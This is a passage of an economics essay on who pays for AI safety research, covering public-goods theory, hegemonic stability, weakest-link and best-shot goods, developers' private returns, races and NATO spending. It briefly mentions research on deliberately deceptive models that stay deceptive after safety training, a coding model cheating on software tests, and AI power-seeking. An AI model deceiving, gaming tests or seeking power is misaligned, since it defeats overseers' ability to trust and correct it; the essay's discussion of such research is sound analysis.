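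Neutrality also limits how much a group gains from becoming richer. With *a* = 0.2 for the richest actor and 0.5 for the middle one, their combined wealth must rise by 6 to produce one more unit of research, compared with 2 if the middle actor were the only contributor. Cornes and Hartley show that the total always responds less to extra wealth than it would if the least willing contributor were the only one. With ten identical contributors who would each spend half of any extra wealth on the good, the total rises by only 1/11 of the group's extra wealth.

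These results depend on strong assumptions. Neutrality fails if contributors have different costs, or if they get a warm glow from their own gifts. It can also fail if the transfers change prices, which might happen if funders were competing for a small number of researchers. AI safety research is also more than one good. If one donor funds only model testing and another funds only research on how models work internally, a transfer between them would normally change how much of each gets done. Cornes and Jun-ichi Itaya found that neutrality can still hold if a third donor funds both kinds, because this donor can move money between them.

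*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experiment that gives some support to the basic result. Researchers unexpectedly moved income between members of a group, and the group's total contribution did not change, whether the transfers made incomes more or less equal. But individuals adjusted their contributions by less than the theory predicts. The total could still stay the same because the smaller cuts by those who lost income offset the smaller increases by those who gained it. Neutrality may therefore be a better guide to a group's total than to any one funder's behaviour.

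### Leading states in the world economy

Scholars of international relations have had a similar debate about whether the world economy needs a leading state. The economist Charles Kindleberger started it with *The World in Depression* (1973), a history of the 1930s. He argued that a stable world economy needs a country that keeps its market open to other countries' surplus goods, lends abroad during downturns, and provides credit in a financial crisis. These services benefit many countries that do not pay for them.

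Britain had stabilised the international economic system before 1914, but by 1931 it no longer had the resources and had to abandon the gold standard. The United States had the resources, but it raised its tariffs in 1930 and had already reduced its foreign lending. Kindleberger argued that the Depression was so deep and long because Britain was unable to stabilise the system and the United States was unwilling to. He concluded that the system needs one country to stabilise it.

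Kindleberger's history supports the distinction between size and willingness better than it supports this conclusion. The United States of 1930 had by far the largest economy but did not lead, so it resembles the richest actor with a low *a*. His evidence also comes mostly from a period without a leader, so it cannot show that several countries acting together would have failed. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen argued in *Golden Fetters* (1992) that even the pre-war gold standard depended on co-operation. In the Baring crisis of 1890, for example, the Bank of England borrowed gold from France and Russia.

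Political scientists turned Kindleberger's argument into a general theory, which Robert Keohane named hegemonic stability theory in 1980. It holds that an open and orderly world economy depends on a hegemon, a state powerful enough to set the rules for others, and tends to break down when the hegemon declines. Stephen Krasner's *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976) compared the distribution of power with the openness of trade from 1820 onwards. The two matched in about half of the periods he examined. One mismatch was the period between the world wars, when American power did not lead to open trade.

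Duncan Snidal criticized the theory's logic in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). He argued that many of the supposed public goods, including open trade, are partly excludable, since a country can close its market to those who do not co-operate. He added that a hegemon strong enough to provide a good may also be strong enough to make others pay for it, so the great may exploit the small, the reverse of Olson's prediction.

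Snidal's main objection was that the theory assumes states cannot act collectively. If a small group of states can do so, it can take over from a declining leader, and supply may even improve. The important number is the size of the smallest coalition whose members all gain by paying, even if everyone else free rides. The economist Thomas Schelling had called this *k*.

The ten equal actors with *v* = 10 buy 10 units in total when each decides separately. If *k* of them form a coalition that acts in its joint interest, it behaves like a single actor with *v* = 10*k* and buys 10*k* units. A coalition of two would buy 20 units at a cost of 10 each, and both members would be worse off than if all ten actors had split the original 10 units equally. A coalition of three would buy 30, and all three would gain even though the other seven paid nothing. A coalition of six would buy 60, as much as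 A bought alone when its *v* was 60.

The coalition of three is also the easiest to hold together. If one member leaves, the remaining two no longer gain from continuing, so the agreement collapses and the member who left loses too. In a coalition of six, a member could leave and expect the other five to continue. Six equal actors can in principle replace a leading actor, but they need a way to prevent departures. The coalition of three doesn't need one, but it supplies only half as much as A.

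### Necessary, sufficient or helpful?

A group can get some research without a leading actor. If the richest actor disappears from the example where all three have *a* = 0.5, the middle actor buys 20 units. Three actors with equal wealth buy 40. A group without a leader gets nothing only if the good is all-or-nothing and no member's own gain covers the cost. This might be true of a very large computing cluster for public research. Even then, a coalition could pay for it, so the group needs either a privileged member or an agreement.

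Wealth is not sufficient either. In the table, an actor with 62.5 percent of the group's wealth contributes nothing if its *a* is 1/6 or less. A willing actor with little wealth can contribute, but crowding out limits how much this adds to the total. Suppose the poorest actor in the original example has *a* = 0.9 instead of 0.5. It gives 13.7 of its 20, but the richest actor reduces its payment from 50 to 43.2 in response, so total research rises by only 6.8.

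One actor with both wealth and a strong preference is enough for substantial supply, but not for the efficient amount unless it also counts the benefit to others. With *a* = 0.5, the others would buy 20 without the richest actor. When the richest actor takes part, it pays 50 but raises the total by only 30, to 50, because the middle actor stops paying. With *a* = 0.2, the richest actor pays 6.7 and raises the total by only 3.3.

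In the model, every contribution adds to the total, which may be too favourable to a leading state in the case of AI. Blomquist and colleagues apply Olson's idea of a privileged group to the great powers. They suggest that a powerful state might benefit the whole world by setting and enforcing safety standards mainly in its own interest, while keeping its technological advantage. But they warn that if great powers act alone, their rivals may respond by racing ahead with AI development. The race could undo some of the safety the leading state had paid for.

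## How the kind of safety work changes who must pay

The models so far add up everyone's contributions. That suits money paid into a common fund, but ten mediocre alignment methods do not add up to a good one, and one developer's strict safeguards do little to reduce the risk from a rival that has none. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer classified public goods by how individual contributions combine into the amount everyone can use. Scott Barrett and Todd Sandler later applied this classification to problems between countries.

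### Four ways for contributions to combine

Let *x*ᵢ be the contribution of actor *i* and *G* the amount of the good available to all. The table shows four rules for calculating *G* from the contributions. Each rule is applied to three developers that contribute 10, 2 and 2, and then again after the leading developer spends 6 more, either on its own effort or on raising the other two developers' contributions by 3 each.

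| Supply type | Formula | *G* at 10, 2, 2 | Leader adds 6 to its own effort | Leader adds 3 to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | *G* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| Best effort | *G* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Weakest effort | *G* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Threshold, *T* = 20 | *G* = 1 if *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ ≥ *T*, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) retells Hirshleifer's example of a public good that depends on the weakest effort, a dike around a circular island. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so nobody gains if one islander builds higher than the rest. Hirshleifer's paper compared goods that depend on the sum of efforts, the best effort and the weakest effort. Sandler's longer list of eight rules, presented to the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2023), includes thresholds.

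Small evaluations of AI models come closest to a sum, in which each contribution adds to the total no matter who paid for it. One team might test whether a model gives dangerous chemistry advice in Hindi and another whether it leaks passwords, and each result fills a gap in coverage. The match is imperfect because two teams may run the same test. Blomquist and colleagues use a different example, the joint development of standards for assessing safety, but a standard is useful mainly because others use the same one. Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), treats standards as a co-ordination problem, like choosing which side of the road to drive on.

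An alignment method is a best-effort good because all developers can adopt the best published method, and a worse method for the same problem adds little. Blomquist and colleagues suggest formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a system meets its specification, as an example.

Protection against deliberate misuse depends on the developer with the weakest safeguards, because someone who wants help with a weapon can try one chatbot after another until one complies. This assumes that the least protected model is capable enough to be useful. Some safeguards don't depend on other developers: if a developer stops its chatbot from giving bad medical advice, its own users benefit even if a rival's chatbot still gives it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier developers, points out that developers also depend on the most careless among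 them because a disaster at one company could turn the public against the whole industry.

An experiment that requires training a model as large as the best commercial ones has a threshold, because half the necessary chips will not produce half the result. A computing cluster has less of a threshold, since researchers can do useful work on a small one. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) discusses a very large "AI Safety Project" modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN and the fusion reactor ITER. It would have its own engineers, a large supply of computing power and access to developers' models.

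### When one actor can pay alone

With a best-effort good, only the largest contribution counts. In the table, the two smaller developers could each raise their contribution from 2 to 5, or stop contributing, and *G* would still be 10. Nobody else has a reason to pay unless they can overtake the leading actor, so it pays alone. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* that free riding would be greatest for goods of this type, and their laboratory experiments strongly confirmed it.

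A small donor can still help, but only by giving to the leading project. If the two smaller developers had each put their 2 units into the leader's project, *G* would have been 14. This is an argument for pooling money. The leading project has to be large, but it does not need a large funder, because ten donors who jointly fund one strong laboratory do as well as one donor who gives the same total.

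When a project has a threshold, one member of a privileged group can pay for all of it. If the group is not privileged but the combined benefit exceeds the cost, Barrett thinks the project will probably still go ahead, provided the beneficiaries can co-ordinate. Barrett cites CERN and ITER, which probably no single country would have found worth building.

Co-ordination is easier here than with a sum because one missing contribution can make the whole project fail. In the table, the developers have 14 of the 20 units they need. An actor that values the experiment at 8 would pay for the last 6 because they secure the benefit of all 20, but it would never pay for all 20 itself. Contributing early is harder because an actor may lose its money if the others don't follow, so it may hold back out of fear rather than greed. A leading actor can remove this fear by promising to cover any shortfall.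 Pledges that take effect only if enough others join can remove it without a leader.

### When the leader must pay for others

In the weakest-effort row of the table, a leading actor can't raise everyone's protection by improving only its own safeguards. Suppose three developers have safeguards at levels 10, 2 and 2, and each further level costs 1 per developer. Everyone's protection is at level 2, the lowest of the three. If the leading developer goes from 10 to 11, it spends 1 and the common level stays at 2. To raise the common level to 5, it must pay 3 for each rival.

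Whether it would want to depends on its willingness to pay. Suppose the leader values the common level at 10·ln *G* and each of the others values it at 2·ln *G*. These values fit the starting positions, because another level is worth exactly its cost of 1 to the leader at level 10 and to the others at level 2. Raising both rivals by one level costs the leader 2, so it continues until

10/*G* = 2,

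which gives *G* = 5. It spends 6 and gains about 9.2. The other two gain about 1.8 each without paying anything extra. The leader still stops too early, since another level is worth 14/*G* to the three developers together, and they would gain by going up to 7.

The rivals will not catch up by themselves. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to the 1983 paper, shows that each actor matches the others only up to a ceiling. The common level is therefore the lowest ceiling in the group, here 2. If the leader cared only about the common level, it would cut its own safeguards to 2 as well. It presumably stays at 10 to protect its customers and reputation.

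The bill of 3 + 3 also assumes that the rivals keep paying for their first two levels. Each wants only a level of 2, so if the leader gave each of them three levels of safeguards without conditions, they could stop their own spending and the common level would be 3. To reach 5, the leader would have to supply all five levels to both rivals, which would cost 10, more than the 9.2 it would gain. Unconditional cash would not raise safety in this example, because a developer that already has the level it wants would spend the money on something else.

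The subsidy must therefore pay only for what the recipient would not have done anyway. The Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries follows this principle by covering the "agreed incremental costs" of meeting their obligations. According to Barrett, the fund had raised $1.6 billion by 2006 without serious problems of non-payment. Countries that refuse the money and stay out of the treaty also face trade restrictions. A leading state could similarly penalize a careless AI developer by denying it market access, but a donor cannot, and a leading developer can usually offer only money and know-how.

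If even one rival refuses, the leader's money doesn't raise the common level. Paying 3 to the other rival gives levels of 10, 5 and 2, so the common level is still 2. The common level may also stay where it is if there are too many rivals. With five developers at level 2, raising the common level by one costs the leader 5 and is worth at most 5 to it, so it has no reason to pay. A government or donor that wanted to pay for the safeguards would face the same problems.

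A larger group is therefore a disadvantage here, unlike with the shared compiler that Oliver and Marwell described, where each newcomer might be the one who pays. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of maintaining adequate safeguards, the chance that all of them do is about 73 percent with three developers and 35 percent with ten. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites the "unilateralist's curse": as more actors decide separately with imperfect knowledge, it becomes more likely that one of them will do something harmful by mistake, even if they all mean well.

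### How strict is the weakest-effort rule?

Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-effort goods, since an actor that shirks also reduces its own protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments support this, since subjects free rode least under the weakest-effort rule. But the argument assumes that an actor gains nothing else by shirking. An AI developer that drops a safeguard saves money and may attract customers its competitors turn away, while those competitors bear much of the damage. For this reason, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that care will be well below the efficient level. The experiments are a better guide to how developers behave when they all want roughly the same level of protection.

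They also give little support to the idea of leading by example. In *Conditional cooperation in two public goods games*, Croson, Fatas and Neugebauer found that participants matched what others gave in the ordinary game, where contributions add up, but matched the minimum in the weakest-effort game. A developer at level 10 would therefore have no effect on a rival that is matching one at level 2. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) found that when participants did not know how much they needed to contribute, groups under the weakest-effort rule were much less likely to reach the target, because nobody could make up for one low contribution. The same uncertainty did not affect contributions when they were added together.

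The strict rule probably exaggerates, however. Arce and Sandler think that pure weakest-effort and best-effort goods are uncommon among global problems, and prefer milder versions that they call "weaker-link" and "better-shot". Hirshleifer's correction gives a formula that covers the weaker-link case. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give each a weight:

*G* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

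If every weight is 1, *G* is the ordinary sum. If *w*₁ is 1 and the rest are 0, *G* is the weakest effort. Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 lie in between, and with them levels of 10, 2 and 2 give a *G* of 5.5. If the leading developer spends 6 more on itself, *G* rises to 7. If it splits the 6 equally between its rivals, *G* rises to 10, which is three times the increase. These intermediate weights seem closer to the truth about safeguards, since a strict developer stops some people who would not bother to look for another chatbot.

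### Discovering a method and adopting it

A safety method has to be discovered only once, so discovery is a best-effort good. Many developers then have to adopt the method, and adoption is closer to a weakest-effort good, at least for safeguards against misuse. Blomquist and colleagues recommend concentrating resources on a few hard technical problems and ensuring that everyone can use the solutions.

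Barrett's example is polio. An American charity, the March of Dimes, paid for the research behind both of the main vaccines, and the whole world could use the results. Eradicating polio is a different task, because it fails if the virus survives in even one country.

The smallpox campaign shows how reluctant rich countries can be to pay for adoption. It received about $100 million in outside aid over roughly ten years, and eradication has saved the United States alone about $150 million a year. The United States could have paid for all of this aid and recovered the money within a year. Yet voluntary contributions only trickled in, and the poor countries where smallpox remained paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it at home. Barrett thinks this was mainly because governments did not understand how much they would save. Beneficiaries may therefore be unwilling to pay much for even a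 large benefit if they have not noticed it.

Smallpox was also an easier case than AI safeguards are likely to be. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong reason to eliminate it too, because it could then stop vaccinating. The last AI developer without a safeguard may instead have a reason to hold out, since it has the least competition for customers who dislike safeguards. In Barrett's terms, smallpox was a co-ordination game, while AI safeguards may be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each actor does better by defecting whatever the others do.

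Research can make safeguards easier to adopt by lowering their cost. Suppose the leading developer publishes a method that halves the cost of each level of safeguards. The two rivals now stop at level 4, where another level is worth 0.5 to each of them, so the common level doubles without any subsidy. If the leader then offers to pay for further levels, raising both rivals by one level costs it 1 instead of 2, and the 6 that previously raised them from 2 to 5 now raises them from 4 to 10.

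Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods*, study a model where actors do not know one another's costs. They show that lowering even one actor's likely costs benefits everyone. When contributions add up instead, an actor that becomes more productive may lose because others leave more of the work to it. In the weakest-link case, a leading actor thus has good reason to publish cheap safeguards and help its rivals use them, unless it would lose more from stronger competition than it gains from a safer industry.

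Whoever subsidises adoption must also be able to check it. Barrett describes how early agreements on oil pollution limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, which nobody could monitor. A 1970s treaty instead required separate tanks for oil and ballast water. Inspectors could see the tanks, ports could turn away ships without them, and by 2003 the treaty covered almost 97 percent of the world's tonnage. A safeguard inside an AI model is harder to inspect than a tank, and a developer can weaken it after an inspection.

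### Uncertain research and parallel efforts

Under the best-effort rule, a second research team can be worth funding because funders don't know in advance which team will succeed. Suppose each team costs 10 and has an independent 30 percent chance of finding a method worth 100 to the group. The first team adds 30 in expected value. The second matters only if the first fails, so it adds 21. The third adds 14.7, the fourth adds 10.3, and the fifth adds 7.2, which is less than its cost. The group should fund four teams, which gives it a 76 percent chance of success.

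If the benefit is split 60, 25 and 15 among A, B and C, as in the earlier example, A alone would fund only two teams, because a third is worth just 8.8 to it. Two teams have a 51 percent chance of success. B and C would not fund even one. Uncertainty therefore brings back the shortfall, because the leading actor still pays for everything but funds too few attempts.

Parallel work can be worthwhile even when the first team succeeds. Arce and Sandler cite the two polio vaccines as a better-shot good, since the second-best effort also brought benefits. In their numerical model, each unit of effort costs 2. When one actor provides two units and another provides none, the provider's net gain is 3 and the free rider's is 7. If the free rider adds one unit, its own gain is still 7 but the provider's rises to 5. The second funder breaks even on that unit, so it has no positive reason to provide it.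 More effort is also not always better, since with three actors the group does best when two make a full effort and the third makes none.

A single AI safety donor could support several rival approaches, as the March of Dimes did when it paid for both polio vaccines. But the calculation assumes that the teams' chances of success are independent. If one donor chooses all four teams because they share its view of the problem, they may all fail for the same reason, and the fourth team will add much less than 10.3. Several funders who disagree about which research is promising may therefore achieve more than a single funder could with the same total budget.

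## What a developer gains from its own safety research

A developer often gets more from research it does itself than from the same research done by others, because the work may improve its product or reputation. The examples so far mostly leave out this extra benefit. Because of it, a developer may pay for safety work that also benefits its rivals, even if it doesn't care about them.

### One purchase, two products

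Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, modelled purchases that produce a private and a public benefit at the same time. Each unit an actor buys gives it *r* units of a private benefit and adds *s* units to a total that everybody shares. At a price of *p*, the actor keeps buying until

*p* = *r* · *MB*(private) + *s* · *MB*(shared),

where both marginal benefits are the actor's own. If *r* is zero, this is an ordinary public good. If *r* is large, the actor may buy a lot even when the shared benefit means little to it.

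In the example where A, B and C value the total amount of research at 60, 25 and 15 times ln *G*, A bought 60 units and the others bought none. Suppose each also gets a private return of 12·ln *q* from the *q* units it does itself. The formula is the same as for the warm glow, but the return is now a better product rather than the satisfaction of giving. A now buys about 48 units, B 17 and C 15, so the total rises to 80 and A's share of the cost falls from 100 to 60 percent. A is also less essential, because the other two would buy 45 units without it, compared with 25 if they had no private return.

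Because research now also improves products, the efficient amount rises from 100 to 136, and the group reaches only about 59 percent of it. With these numbers, private returns spread the cost among more actors but do little to reduce the shortfall.

B and C contribute only because their private return comes from doing the research themselves. If a method published by A would improve B's product as much as B's own research would, B could wait for A. A reputation for safety research is harder to gain by waiting, since the credit goes to whoever did the work.

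Cornes and Sandler also show that an actor may contribute more when others do, if the shared benefit makes the private one more valuable. A common testing framework such as Inspect might have this effect, because a developer's own tests are more useful when it can compare the results with other people's. In that case, free riding doesn't necessarily get worse as the group grows, and Warr's neutrality result no longer holds, as with the warm glow.

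### The private returns

Safety research benefits a developer most directly by making its product more useful. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more helpful. Research on honesty could similarly open markets in medicine and finance, where false answers can do serious harm.

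Safety research can also prevent incidents that would drive away customers, and help a developer comply with the law. Some researchers are working on "unlearning", which removes selected knowledge from a trained model. A developer could use unlearning to convince a regulator that its model contains little information about biological weapons. The developer could also use it to delete someone's personal data, as European law may require, without retraining the whole model.

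A good safety record may help with recruitment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which covered a safety pause at OpenAI, listed several recent departures from the company, including its head of safety systems and its head of ethics. These departures don't show how much a larger research budget would help keep such staff.

Safety research can also reduce a developer's liability, but this benefit is limited. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that a company cannot lose more than it is able to pay. If a company worth $50 billion could cause an accident with $500 billion in damage, it has reason to count only a tenth of the harm.

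Finally, evidence of danger can influence regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say this could amount to regulatory capture, where rules intended for safety end up protecting the largest companies. The warnings may still be correct, but a developer that hopes to influence regulation has more reason to study its competitors' risks than its own.

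### Selling safety to other companies

A developer that sells its model to other businesses may be able to charge more for a safer one. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how much safety this would pay for. One provider supplies a language model to at least two competing firms, for example travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider loses nothing directly. The companies act in this order:

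1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give the model, *n*.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over an access fee.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training to add for its own use, *k*.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Both *n* and *k* measure the amount of training data. A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β.

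Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the penalty for imperfect safety, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own data.

Each firm adds training until *k* + *n*^ρ reaches a target, which is higher when the firm has more to gain from lower costs. If the provider does more training, the firms do less, and the total stays the same until they have stopped training. The crowding out is complete, as it is when an outside donor gives to research that A would have funded anyway.

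The provider invests because a safer model earns higher fees, but it shares the gain with the firms. Suppose there are ten firms with a target of 8, each unit of data costs 1, and ρ is 0.5. If the provider charges a subscription and captures half of the gain, Tsoy's formulas give *n* = 6.25. Industry profit would be highest at *n* = 25, given how the firms respond. The chatbots are equally safe in both cases, but at *n* = 6.25 each firm adds 5.5 units itself instead of 3. The industry spends about 60 on training instead of 54 because ten firms repeat work that the provider could have done once. Together the firms would gain by paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates its fee separately, after the provider has invested. If the firms do no training of their own, the provider's underinvestment also makes the chatbots less safe.

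The provider's training is a club good, since only paying customers benefit from it, but the provider may still invest too little in it. If the provider published its methods and competitors used them, it would probably recover even less of the methods' value.

The competing firms, by contrast, invest more than is best for industry profit. A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from the others. Much of its gain is their loss, which it ignores when deciding how much to invest. With ten firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), lowering one firm's costs is worth four times as much to that firm as to the industry. In that case, if β is 1, each firm's safety target is twice the level that would maximise industry profit. This may not be too much safety for the public, because industry profit leaves out the harm accidents do to customers.

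Tsoy's model covers smaller errors, such as insults and unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer as a company adds training data. The model excludes catastrophic risks. A company can observe the smaller errors and weigh their cost against the cost of more training. It has no comparable record for a catastrophe that has never happened, and its customers cannot easily tell whether they are paying for protection against one.

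### When a weak rule lowers safety

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for the firms never lowers total safety training. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a weak standard can reduce safety if it applies only to the firm that adapts the model.

In the simplest example, a general-purpose developer improves a model's safety first and a specialist firm then improves it further. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the amount it adds. If they share revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5 and each makes a profit of about 0.19.

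Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 that the two companies already achieve. The developer can stop investing, because the specialist will provide the whole 0.49 rather than leave the market. The developer's contribution then falls from half of the total to nothing, although safety falls by only 0.01. Its profit rises to about 0.25, while the specialist's falls to about 0.005. Losing the developer's contribution could matter more in practice, since many specialists can share a developer's safety work.

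A stronger rule for both companies can benefit everyone. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. A voluntary agreement on these levels would not hold, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

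Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues used a simple cost function and did not model competition and bargaining directly. Both papers are theoretical, so they show what could happen but not how often it does. Still, the backfiring result gives regulators a reason to consider both companies when they write a rule for one.

### Safety in a race

Competition between the general-purpose developers can weaken their incentives to invest in safety. Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, argue that market pressure, liability and regulation normally encourage companies to make safe products. These incentives are weaker in AI because customers cannot easily judge how safe a system is, much of the harm falls on other people, and regulators have little experience with the technology. If being first is valuable, a developer may also cut back on safety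 to move faster, and its rivals may do the same to keep up.

Suppose two developers each earn 3 if both take care and 1 if neither does. If only one takes care, it earns 0 and the other earns 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both cut corners and earn 1 each. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. If fines or lost customers reduce the 4 to 2, a developer does better by taking care if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Its best choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the other developer, as well as on all four payoffs.

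Joint safety research can lower the cost of taking precautions and show each developer what the others are working on. But the argument holds only if being first is a real advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants sometimes do better, partly because they can copy the leader's research. Askell and colleagues also treat companies as caring only about profit, an assumption they consider a worst case.

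American nuclear operators faced a similar problem after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because one operator's carelessness could damage them all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how they set up an institute that inspects plants, does research and shares good practice. It relies mainly on peer pressure, but a federal regulator can revoke the licence of an operator that ignores the institute. According to Askell and colleagues, a comparable programme in the chemical industry was less successful, perhaps because no regulator backed it.

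Repeated competition may also restrain developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)* models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI, and shows that the threat of a future race can lead them to go slowly now. However, safety progresses at a fixed rate in the model, so the paper does not address who pays for that progress.

More safety research may not make up for the speed of a race. In Gan's illustrative model, three racing developers take AI from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Requiring each developer to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, instead of 5 percent, lowers that chance to about 54 percent. A shared limit on capability research stretches the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to about 4 percent. The figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions,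 but they illustrate how safety research may need time as well as money.

### Work with little private return

A developer has little reason to fund research that would help its rivals as much as itself. An expensive new approach to training safe models may be worth its cost to developers collectively but not to any one of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that companies will keep refining methods such as learning from human feedback, while exploratory research with large upfront costs will be underfunded.

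The benefits of long-range theory may also come too late for any current product. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* puts "safety by design" in this category, including attempts to build AI systems with mathematical proofs that their risk is below some limit. Such systems might at first be less capable than ordinary ones, and no regulator can require a scientific breakthrough. Research on reducing a model's tendency to seek power has a related problem, because the ability to pursue a goal persistently also makes an AI agent commercially useful.

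According to the same report, companies will probably do little work on risks from AI systems interacting with one another. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and helped cause a brief loss of roughly a trillion dollars in share value. If systems from several companies caused such an accident, it might be hard to say which company should have prevented it.

Some findings may embarrass the company that pays for them. Researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive people to test whether safety methods remove the deception. The results could alarm the public or encourage stricter regulation. They could also increase the developer's liability, since a court is more likely to find a company negligent if it knew about a danger. Discovering a problem that it cannot fix may therefore raise a company's legal risk, even though fixing a problem can lower it.

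*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research (2025)* argues that companies also neglect research on how deployed systems affect people. It gives the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. Users may enjoy this, so a study that finds it harmful could recommend a change that makes the product less popular.

These predictions leave out what the people who run a company care about. Anthropic, for instance, published a study in 2024 showing that models trained to be deceptive could stay deceptive after safety training. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* deliberately excludes such motives from its analysis, although concern about large-scale AI risks was important to the founding of all three companies it covers. It says these motives may matter less as the financial stakes grow.

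### When a leader publishes

Once a developer has paid for research, publishing it costs little, but may give away an advantage. A self-interested developer publishes if

reputation + benefit from safer rivals > lost lead + cost of publishing.

A developer has more reason to publish safety research that reveals little about how to build a better model. If the leading developer publishes a test for dangerous chemistry advice, it gets credit for the test, and its rivals may become less likely to cause an accident that damages the whole industry. The leader may gain the most from this protection because it has the most business to lose.

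A developer has more reason to keep a safety method private when the method also improves its product. Suppose a developer finds a way to stop its coding model from cheating on software tests. The model becomes safer and writes better code, so publishing the method would help competitors catch up. A paper can also reveal capability secrets outside its main result, for example by describing how the company trains its models or what an unreleased model can do. The leader has more to lose from this than a developer that is behind, so it may publish more of the safety work that can be separated from capabilities and less of the rest.

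*On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for withholding important safety findings for commercial gain. According to the post, more ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write a paper, probably explain most unpublished safety work. Either way, other teams may repeat the research, or build stronger models without the protection it offers. A commenter on the post points out that scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI on tasks they cannot fully check, can also improve capabilities. Developers may therefore keep it private by default.

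Secrecy can also protect the public. Publishing the details of a safeguard may help someone get around it, and some methods could help a hostile government. A developer can sometimes publish the evidence that a safeguard works and share the details only with other developers. But outsiders may not be able to tell whether the developer is withholding a method for security or for profit.

In Gan's model, the commercial reason for secrecy comes from the race itself. If every developer immediately published all its capability findings, nobody could get ahead, and developers would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. A developer that published alone would just lose its lead. Gan notes that real publication is slower and less complete, and that foreign rivals can read the results.

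### The cost advantage of the leader

The leading developer may be able to do some safety research more cheaply than anyone else, because it already has the models, chips and staff. It can also study a model before release, when there is still time to change it. An outsider would first have to train a comparable model, which it may not be able to afford. In the models of contribution discussed earlier, an actor with lower costs has reason to contribute more, so this is a reason to expect the leader to pay most.

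A developer's advantage is smaller for some kinds of work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* suggests that universities may be well suited to interpretability research, because much of it does not require the largest models. Experiments on deliberately deceptive models also use fairly simple systems, and theoretical work needs even less access to models.

When researchers need a leading model, its owner can give them access. Askell and colleagues describe how OpenAI shared GPT-2 with a small number of research partners before releasing it fully. A government or donor can then pay for the researchers and the computing power. Providing access costs the owner little, which is a reason to provide it, but that does not settle who should pay for the rest.

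Lending is especially useful for research that might embarrass the developer, since the company that can do it most cheaply may be the least willing. But outside researchers are less independent if the developer can choose them, limit their experiments or block publication, because it can still prevent or suppress research it would not have funded itself.

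## Who paid in defence, medicine and open-source software

Better spending figures exist for three other goods that non-payers can share: the defence of the NATO allies, research on diseases of poor countries, and the open-source software that secures much of the internet. These figures provide a test of whether leading actors pay disproportionately, and help separate three possible reasons for paying: an actor's size, its stakes (what it could itself gain or lose) and its values (its concern for others).

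### Defence spending in NATO

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) treated deterrence, NATO's main product, as a public good, since defending Belgium against the Soviet Union cost almost nothing extra once the alliance was defending France and Germany. It predicted that allies with larger economies would spend a larger percentage of their income on defence.

To test this, they ranked 14 allies by gross national product (GNP) in 1964, and again by the percentage of GNP that each spent on defence. The correlation was 0.49, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For 1960 it was 0.635. Both were statistically significant, and the 1964 pattern remained when they allowed for income per head.

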